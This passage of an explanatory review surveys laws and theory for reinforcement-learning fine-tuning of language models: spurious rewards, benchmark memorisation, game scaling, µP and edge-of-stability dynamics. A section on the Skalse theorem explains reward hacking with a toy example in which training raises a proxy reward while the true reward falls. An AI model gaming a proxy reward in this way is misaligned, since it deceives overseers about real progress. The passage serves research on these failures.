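The coin toss carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The researchers repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under most of the rules, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

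A saturating curve could probably have fitted all five Qwen runs. But an engineer couldn't have learned from the good fit whether the reward contributed to the improvement, and the constants would have been useless for Llama.

The result is puzzling because random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, which keeps a lucky reward from raising a rare token's probability by much. But with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping never stops its rise. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does.

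Before training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for answers without code. After the training, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

However, the model's more frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 90% would have lifted total accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have lifted it to 60.9%. The model trained with random rewards reached 70.8%, so at least 9.9 points must have come from more accurate answers of one kind or both.

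Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive limits on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias is too small to teach the model anything, although clipping does lower entropy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that the outcome depends on the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded, so random training does it less damage.

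The same experiments exposed a limit of the covariance formula for entropy. Random advantages are unrelated to the probabilities of the answers, so the formula predicts no change in entropy, but Chen and colleagues saw entropy change. The formula ignores clipping and higher-order terms. Higher-order terms can matter, for example, when a policy is split evenly between two tokens. A random push to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever token gains, so pushes that cancel on average still reduce entropy.

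### Memory, measurement or readiness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate was zero. These results are very strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems.

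Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged it. There is a similar hint in the original study's results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

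Part of the original gain may also be a measurement artefact. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that some of the papers reported starting scores that were too low. Wu and colleagues found that the prompt format can cause this. Putting a Qwen base model's prompts into the official chat format lowered its accuracy considerably, and much of the apparent gain from training was a recovery of that lost accuracy.

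Memorisation does not explain all the gains from faulty rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found large gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B, which showed weaker signs of recalling memorised problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and produced gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic. They used OLMo 2, whose developers have published checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from throughout its training. The table gives the average gain after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

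| Checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B | Correct rewards (points) | Random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens of pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused data | Large | 26.8 |

Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% accuracy and produced most of the average gain of 26.8. An experimenter who did only one run would have had about an even chance of missing the effect. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether random rewards work.

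To test whether the answers or the model mattered more, Mao and colleagues also saved a set of answers with random rewards and trained both later checkpoints on the same set. With answers from the end of pretraining, the checkpoint that had written them reached at most 9.5%, while one run of the slightly later checkpoint reached 80.0%. Both trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the account based on model strength cannot explain this difference by itself.

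In another test, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens. If the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that the model already had abilities it was not using, and that training on task-like prompts could bring them out. They allow that the change may be shallow, for example that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

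These results suggest that a law's constants may be hard to predict from a simple property of the starting model. Two OLMo checkpoints scored 3.5% before training, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. With random rewards, the average gain varied erratically, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, across twelve checkpoints from the last stage of training. Pretraining loss was a much better predictor in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, but those experiments used correct rewards and models that had all gone through the same kind of training.

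*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, calls the cause of the Qwen gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It adds that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful. Without settling the dispute, engineers can guard against this by fitting a law on new problems and running a control with random rewards. If the control follows nearly the same curve, the law describes how easily the model changes rather than what it learns from the reward.

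### Other tasks: two games and a hundredfold range

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models, and researchers can test whether laws of the same form hold in very different tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in October 2026, tested this in two video games, a simple shooting game called Starpilot and a survival game called Craftax, which has fighting and underground levels. The agents were small networks that learned from scratch with an older algorithm, A2C.

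The researchers tried many learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes on small budgets and fitted power laws to the best settings. They then used these laws to choose settings for budgets ten times larger than any in the fit, and compared the results with the best they could find by search.

| Prediction for ten times the compute | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Average return with predicted settings, and with the best settings found | 32.0 and 32.3 | 63.5 and 64.8 |
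| Error in the best model size | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Growth of the best model size with compute | $C^{0.44}$ | $C^{0.43}$ |

The exponents for model size are nearly the same in both games, although the other constants differ. Defenders of refitting hope for this pattern. But two games are a small sample, and both used the same algorithm.

Predicting performance was harder. The usual measure is the average return, which is the mean total reward per game. It can jump when an agent discovers a new source of points, so it may not follow a smooth curve. In Craftax, a log-linear law for the average return fitted poorly and gave a very large error at ten times the compute.

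The researchers therefore borrowed the Elo rating from chess. They ran every trained agent on the same set of game levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and the share of wins determined the ratings. The ratings followed

$$\text{Elo} = a + d\,\log_{10} C$$

with $d$ equal to 241 in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Ten times the compute therefore gives an agent that beats its predecessor on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax.

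Elo is more predictable because it uses only the order of the returns. Beating a rival by one point counts the same as beating it by a thousand, so a sudden jump in the reward has less effect. But one cannot tell from a rating how many points an agent will score, and the rating has meaning only relative to the other agents in the comparison. A company could not use an Elo law to predict whether a model will solve 60% or 70% of its customers' problems.

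The longest test used 100 times the compute of the largest run in the original fit. The law predicted ratings of 1,392 and 2,267, but the agents reached 1,312 and 2,186, each about 80 points short. That is an error of 11 percentage points in win rate, and by the law's own slope, each agent performed like one trained with less than half the compute. The shortfall may come partly from poor settings rather than the performance law, since searching for the best settings at that scale would have taken too much compute. The Craftax agent still achieved 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it used over thirty times as much experience.

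The smooth trend also hid a reversal in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, lost to it at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and beat it again at $10^{15}$. The researchers trace this to the game's design. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy. Later they learn to find the dungeon entrance, which is worth more, and they stop fighting on the way. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require extra capacity, so the smaller model benefits from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

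A law fitted only to the middle of this range would have implied that larger budgets call for smaller models. The researchers left the lowest budget out of their Craftax fits because of this reversal. They also argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments, since the reversal depends on where the designers put a door and how they set the rewards. A different algorithm might not show the reversal.

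Their argument applies fairly well to language models, where one skill can also displace another when a run mixes several kinds of task. The study also cites more encouraging work on board games by Andy Jones, who found in 2021 that the Elo law changes predictably with the size of the board. Predictable changes like these would make the law easy to refit for a new board size, but the tasks that companies add to a training mixture rarely differ by a single number.

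### Other recipes: sharpening or expanding

Some proposed regularities are qualitative and cover every training recipe. The most disputed is that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the frequency of answers the base model could already find but adds no new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supported this claim with experiments on several model families, algorithms and kinds of task. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when each had many. The reasoning in the trained models' answers was also already probable under the base model. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new reasoning patterns.

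The main early challenge was ProRL, a training method that Mingjie Liu and colleagues published a month later. They reported that a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning could solve some problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. Such results are hard to interpret for a commercial model because nobody outside the company knows what its pretraining data contained.

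*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small artificial setting that the researchers fully controlled. Its puzzles use strings of letters and a list of rules for shortening them. If "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers pretrained a small network on single steps like these, then used GRPO to train it to reduce long strings to one letter, rewarding only the final result.

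They also limited answers to 256 tokens, so solutions to harder problems did not fit if written one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps overtook single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations.

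The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled, while GRPO kept improving. A law fitted to the early part of the runs would probably have led an engineer to choose the wrong method. Rejection fine-tuning stalled because it copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

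Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single-step solutions, with 16 attempts at each. The version it started from rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The GRPO-trained model also applied a shortcut that no training problem had required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

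The opposite result came in October from a study of models that people actually use. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they had started from, on problems in physics and mathematics. All the starting models could already write long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each change in Pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from completing more answers before the token limit.
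- Reliability is the change from being right more often in completed answers.
- Reach is the score on problems that the starting model completed eight times and always got wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. With no change in reach, finishing more answers accounts for 22.5 points of the 25.5-point gain, and higher reliability accounts for only 3.

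At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the changes in score, counting both gains and losses. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models were given more tokens. On the problems where training had most improved finishing at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Reliability improved in all 16 recipes whose starting models already finished nearly all their answers.

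Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five held up after further sampling or a reading of the answers. ProRL v2 is a successor to the method that had challenged the sharpening view, and its whole gain in physics came from finishing at its own training limit. This doesn't refute the original ProRL results, which came from other tasks.

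### Why the answers differ

The studies gave their starting models very different chances.

| Study | Starting model | Attempts per problem | Problems that only training made solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Base models from several families | Up to 1,024 | 0–1% on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 |
| Yang | Models that already reasoned at length | 8 | Net gain of at most 2.1 points |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, letter puzzles | Small network that knew only single steps | 1,024 | Many on the two hardest levels |
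| Abdulsalam and colleagues, circuits | Qwen3-4B after practice on single steps | 1,024 | Most of the 57 solved |

Part of the disagreement is about token limits. In the letter puzzles and circuits, the hard problems were hard because a step-by-step solution did not fit within the limit. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them slowly, and Yang would then count much of the gain as finishing rather than reach. The combined steps are still a new skill that generalised, but the base model's failures are partly due to the 256-token limit.

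The rest of the disagreement depends on whether a new combination of old steps counts as new. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 0.1. It completes the solution once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts have only a 1% chance of success. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model completes the solution 59% of the time. This is sharpening, because training only made existing steps more frequent, but the model now solves a problem that no practical amount of sampling would have solved before. Such gains should be less common on standard mathematics benchmarks, where base models have already been trained on most combinations.

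Pretraining also affects which combinations a model can learn. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often shortening steps followed one another in the pretraining data. Networks that had seen long chains of these steps later learned to combine them, while those that had seen just as many steps, but more scattered, mostly did not. As with the OLMo checkpoints, the same reinforcement-learning recipe gave different results depending on details of earlier training that a fine-tuning law leaves out.

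If reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model's existing abilities, a team could estimate the ceiling in a compute law before training began, because the base model's Pass@N for a large N would be a rough upper limit on the trained model's Pass@1. Yang's results suggest that this estimate would work fairly well for released models on mathematics and physics. For the two hardest levels of the letter puzzles, however, it would have predicted a ceiling of zero.

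## What explanation and proof add to a working law

A law can be measured and used long before anyone explains it, as Boyle's gas law was. But a fitted law alone gives no reason to trust it outside the range of the data, no guide to what an untried change will do, and no guarantee about rare cases.

Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, gives an example of the problem with range. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately without representing gravitational forces. Liu and his co-authors found that it did this by continuing ellipses, much as Kepler might have. This works as well as Newton's mechanics for a planet on a regular orbit, so the accuracy of the predictions could not show which method the network used. The geometric method fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still hold.

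### Why sharpness settles at a fixed level

Training has its own law that was explained about eighteen months after it was measured. The law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole dataset. Sharpness rose until it reached about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed there or just above. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. With a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness levelled off near 200. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, sharpness immediately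 began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300.

The number $2/\eta$ comes from a short calculation. Take a loss with one parameter and constant curvature $a$:

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}a x^2$$

Its gradient is $ax$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $a < 2/\eta$. With a curvature of $a = 20$ and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.09$, the factor is −0.8, and ten steps reduce the distance to about a tenth. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2. The parameter overshoots the minimum by more each time, and after ten steps it is about six times as far away as at the start.

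A network's loss is roughly quadratic near any given point, so the same threshold applies there. But real runs keep learning after their sharpness passes $2/\eta$, when they should diverge according to this calculation.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why by including the next term in the approximation, which describes how the curvature itself changes. Let $x$ be the size of the swings in the sharpest direction, and $y$ the amount by which sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, they found

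$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\Big(\alpha - \beta\,\frac{x_t^2}{2}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly ordinary training pushes sharpness up, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the swings push it down. While sharpness is above the threshold, the swings grow. Once they exceed $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, sharpness starts to fall. It eventually drops below the threshold, the swings die down, and the cycle begins again. If $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, sharpness starts to fall once the swings exceed 4.

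The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable and that training tends to raise sharpness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also analysed the behaviour rigorously in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, but for a simple function they constructed for the purpose. Why sharpness rises is still mostly unknown. Simon and colleagues report proofs for networks without nonlinearities, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

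Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, went on to predict whole training runs. They gave up on following each swing and described only the average path of the weights $w$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\Big]$$

$S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. The researchers calculated $\sigma^2$ as the one value that keeps sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$, rather than fitting it to the run. The equation covers one unstable direction, and a longer version covers any number. Across six network designs, the predicted path generally stayed close to the real one, while the standard approximation, which leaves out the sharpness term, drifted away.

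The derivation extends the law to cases that nobody has measured. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step over into the next. For standard momentum with coefficient $m$ and learning rate $\eta$, the same calculation on a quadratic gives a threshold of $(2+2m)/\eta$. With $m = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is 380. Someone who had only measured plain gradient descent would have predicted 200. In the 2021 experiments with momentum, sharpness leveled off at the derived threshold.

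The derivation also shows where to expect failure. The threshold assumes full-batch training, and with random batches, sharpness does not settle at any fixed value. The central-flow equation becomes less accurate at high learning rates, in networks with abrupt changes of slope, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss in language-model pretraining. Solving it is practical only for small networks. It also doesn't yet cover momentum or random batches, so it can't be applied directly to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which typically combines random samples with AdamW, an optimizer that uses momentum. But because the derivation treats the loss as a black box, it should remain valid for future network designs.

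### Setting the learning rate of an untried model

Theory came before measurement for maximal update parameterisation (µP), a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates as its width, the number of units in each layer, grows. Engineers have to choose a learning rate before a large run, which is too expensive to repeat with ten different values. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that in one simple network with standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The paper used µP to remove most of this shift, so that engineers could tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

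The main idea comes from adding up many small terms. A unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Initial weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep it steady. An update is different because it pushes each weight in a direction that depends on its input. With the Adam optimiser, every weight moves by about $\eta$, and if all these movements line up with the inputs, the sum changes by

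$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i |x_i| \approx \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|}$$

Nothing cancels, so the change grows in proportion to $n$. To keep it the same at every width, the learning rate of the hidden layers has to shrink as $1/n$. A model 16 times as wide needs a sixteenth of the learning rate in those layers. Other layers need different rules, and lowering the rate for the entire network would leave some of them, such as the word embeddings, barely learning.

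The researchers tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to the large one, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The resulting model beat the published scores of the original 6.7-billion-parameter model and was comparable to a model twice its size. However, the new run also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copied settings. A translation experiment is more convincing, in which the researchers copied settings from a model a quarter as wide. Training diverged under the standard rules, but under µP the copied settings did about as well as settings tuned on the full model.

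µP has also worked on newer designs. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested it on networks that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, another way of processing sequences. Under standard rules, the best learning rate fell by a factor of three as the models grew, and reusing the small model's rate carried a penalty of 1.1 to 8.7%. Under µP, the small model's rate worked in all three designs tested.

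µP seems to work partly for a reason that isn't in its derivation. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured how well weight updates line up with inputs during the training of Llama-style language models. The alignment µP assumes held only briefly at the start. After that, a given relative change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so wide and narrow models needed relative updates of equal size.

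Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, provides this. Late in training, the relative size of an update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Suppose a model becomes 16 times as wide and µP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, relative updates shrink to a quarter of their size. If an engineer multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, relative updates stay the same size, and this is the version that transfers well. Kosson and colleagues concluded that µP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could reproduce most of its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

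The infinite-width theory also doesn't explain why, in practice, the best learning rate stops changing at a smaller width than the loss does, as *Tensor Programs V* pointed out. Tuning on a small model depends on this difference. The model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but if its loss had settled too, there would be no point in training a larger one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) proposes that a few components of the loss mostly determine the best learning rate, and that these settle early as width grows. In its experiments, the best rate at a width of 128 was essentially the best at larger widths too.

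Transfer is less reliable when something other than width changes. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings for a short run do not carry over to a longer one without further adjustment. *Tensor Programs V* excludes settings that control overfitting, and warns that transfer may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

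A fitted law can even beat the theory on its own ground. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted the best learning rate as a function of model size $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$\eta \;\propto\; N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the training data lowers it by about 22%. The researchers then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with an extended version of µP. The fitted rate gave better scores on two general-knowledge benchmarks at both sizes.

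A team with the budget for a series of smaller runs may do better with a fitted law than with µP. µP is more useful when a team has tuned only one small model, or wants to try a design for which nobody has fitted a law. Its derivation also identifies a quantity, the alignment between updates and inputs, that researchers could measure to find out what was happening during training. A fitted exponent of −0.22 doesn't identify any such quantity to check.

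### Average reward and rare failures

Both of these approaches, like laws that predict mean reward, focus on average performance, which is usually enough for planning a run. But Simon and colleagues also hope their theory will provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", and accurate predictions of averages can't rule out rare failures.

If one in a million of a model's answers is disastrous, a test with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems has a 1.6% chance of including at least one. If disastrous answers earn 0 instead of 1, they lower the mean reward by a millionth, while the usual margin of error on a ScaleRL ceiling is 0.02. Two models could therefore follow the same reward curve even if one gives disastrous answers a thousand times as often as the other.

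Testing for the failure directly takes many more samples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a team needs about three million answers with no failures. Even then, the result applies only to prompts like those in the test, and a malicious user will look for different ones.

One might hope that a model close to a safe starting model would be safe too. A theorem gives the exact limits of this hope. If the starting model produces some kind of answer with probability $p$ and the trained model produces it with probability $q$, then for any training method

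$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\ge\; q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the starting one. With $p$ at one in a million, a divergence of only 0.1 allows $q$ to be as high as 1.2%, a rise of about 12,000 times. To guarantee that the failure becomes at most ten times as common, a team would have to keep the divergence below about 0.000014, which would leave almost no room for learning. The guarantee is real and holds for every recipe, but it is too weak to be much use.

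### Proxy rewards that nobody can hack

Some theorems are useful because they rule something out. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved one about reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward.

A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with these rewards:

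| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One policy gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time, so its expected proxy and true rewards are both 0.55. Another always gives B, for a proxy reward of 0.60 and a true reward of 0.50. Moving from the first policy to the second during training would look like progress because the proxy reward rises, even though the true reward falls.

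Expected reward is a weighted sum of the answers' probabilities, so each reward has one fixed direction in which it rises fastest as the probabilities change. A proxy with the same direction as the true reward always agrees with it, but if the directions differ at all, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove the equivalent result for sequences of actions. When policies can vary freely in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does, plus trivial ones that give every policy the same score. If a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist.

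The theorem doesn't depend on the optimiser, loss or batch size, so a new recipe cannot make it obsolete. A team therefore cannot make an imperfect reward model unhackable by switching from PPO to GRPO, and has to correct the reward or restrict the policies instead. But the theorem doesn't imply that a given run will go wrong. In the example, a run that fully maximised the proxy would always choose A, which is also the best answer. To estimate when training against a particular proxy starts to do harm, an engineer still needs a measured curve such as the one Gao and colleagues fitted.

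Defenders of measured laws can reply that a guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold, and Kosson and colleagues' measurements of µP support this reply. The assumption of free variation also fails here, strictly speaking, because a language model has far more possible answers than parameters and can't adjust all their probabilities independently. The conclusion probably still holds, because hacking requires only enough freedom to shift probability among a few answers, as in the example.

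A single pair of policies is enough to show that a proxy is hackable. Positive guarantees are more fragile, because a proof that a system is safe has to cover everything the system might do, and one false assumption can invalidate it. For instance, the limit on KL divergence applies only to the prompts on which a team measures the divergence.

### How close solvable models come

Solvable models fall between fitted curves and general theorems. They are learning problems simple enough for theorists to calculate the whole course of training. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, October 2026) presents one. An agent receives information about how a target will move, commits to a complete series of movements, and then earns a reward. In the simplest version, the reward falls with the effort spent and with the agent's final distance from the target.

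The agent learns by REINFORCE, and Vastola and Rajan assume many episodes and a small learning rate, so that random variation averages out. The average movement depends linearly on what the agent knows about the target, and the reward is quadratic, so the part of the plan that is the same in every episode follows a linear equation:

$$\frac{db}{d\tau} = \eta M (b^\star - b)$$

Here $b$ is the current plan, $b^\star$ is the best plan, $\tau$ is training time, $e$ is the weight on effort, and $g$ is the weight on reaching the target. The matrix $M$ sets how quickly each feature of the plan improves. The end point of the path approaches its best value at a rate proportional to $e + g$, and every other feature does so at a rate proportional to $e$.

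With $e = 1$ and $g = 9$, the end point improves ten times as fast as the rest. By the time its error has fallen by 99%, the other errors have fallen by only 37%. The agent therefore learns to reach the target well before it learns to get there efficiently. A curve fitted to its average reward would not show this order. The model also predicts that an untried change, doubling $g$ to 18, would nearly double the speed at which the agent learns to reach the target, without making it learn an efficient path any sooner.

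This agent differs from a language model in two important ways. It fixes its plan in advance, whereas a language model chooses each token based on the tokens it has already written. It also gets useful feedback however far it ends up from the target, while a mathematics checker scores a near miss zero, the same as nonsense. Vastola and Rajan expect that rewarding the agent only for near-successes would make learning much more nonlinear.

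A small calculation shows how much this can change. Suppose an answer consists of $T$ yes-or-no choices, each right with probability $p$, and one adjustable score controls them all, with $p$ as its logistic function. The model earns a reward of 1 only if every choice is right. Following the exact gradient of expected reward gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = T\,p^{\,T+1}(1-p)^2$$

Starting from $p = 0.5$, learning with ten choices is about fifty times slower than with one. It then speeds up about thirtyfold, reaching its peak when $p$ is near 0.85, and slows down again. In the pursuit model, by contrast, errors shrink fastest at the beginning. A theorist who applied that pattern to RLVR would expect quick early progress on hard problems, although a slow start is more likely.

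An older solvable model, the RL perceptron, can also include this kind of all-or-nothing reward, though Vastola and Rajan consider their own model richer in actions and rewards. The derivations of the entropy formula and the S-shaped reward curve are closer to language models because they start from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. But they leave out most of the network, and they can explain the shape of a curve much better than its constants.

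The gap may be smaller than it looks. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear; the parameters move so little that the model's outputs change almost in proportion to the movement. If this also holds in long reinforcement-learning runs, theorists could reasonably treat a network's internal features as fixed, as Huang's and Cheng's groups did in their proofs. Researchers could test this by comparing the outputs of saved checkpoints with the linear prediction from the starting model and recording how far into a run the two agree.
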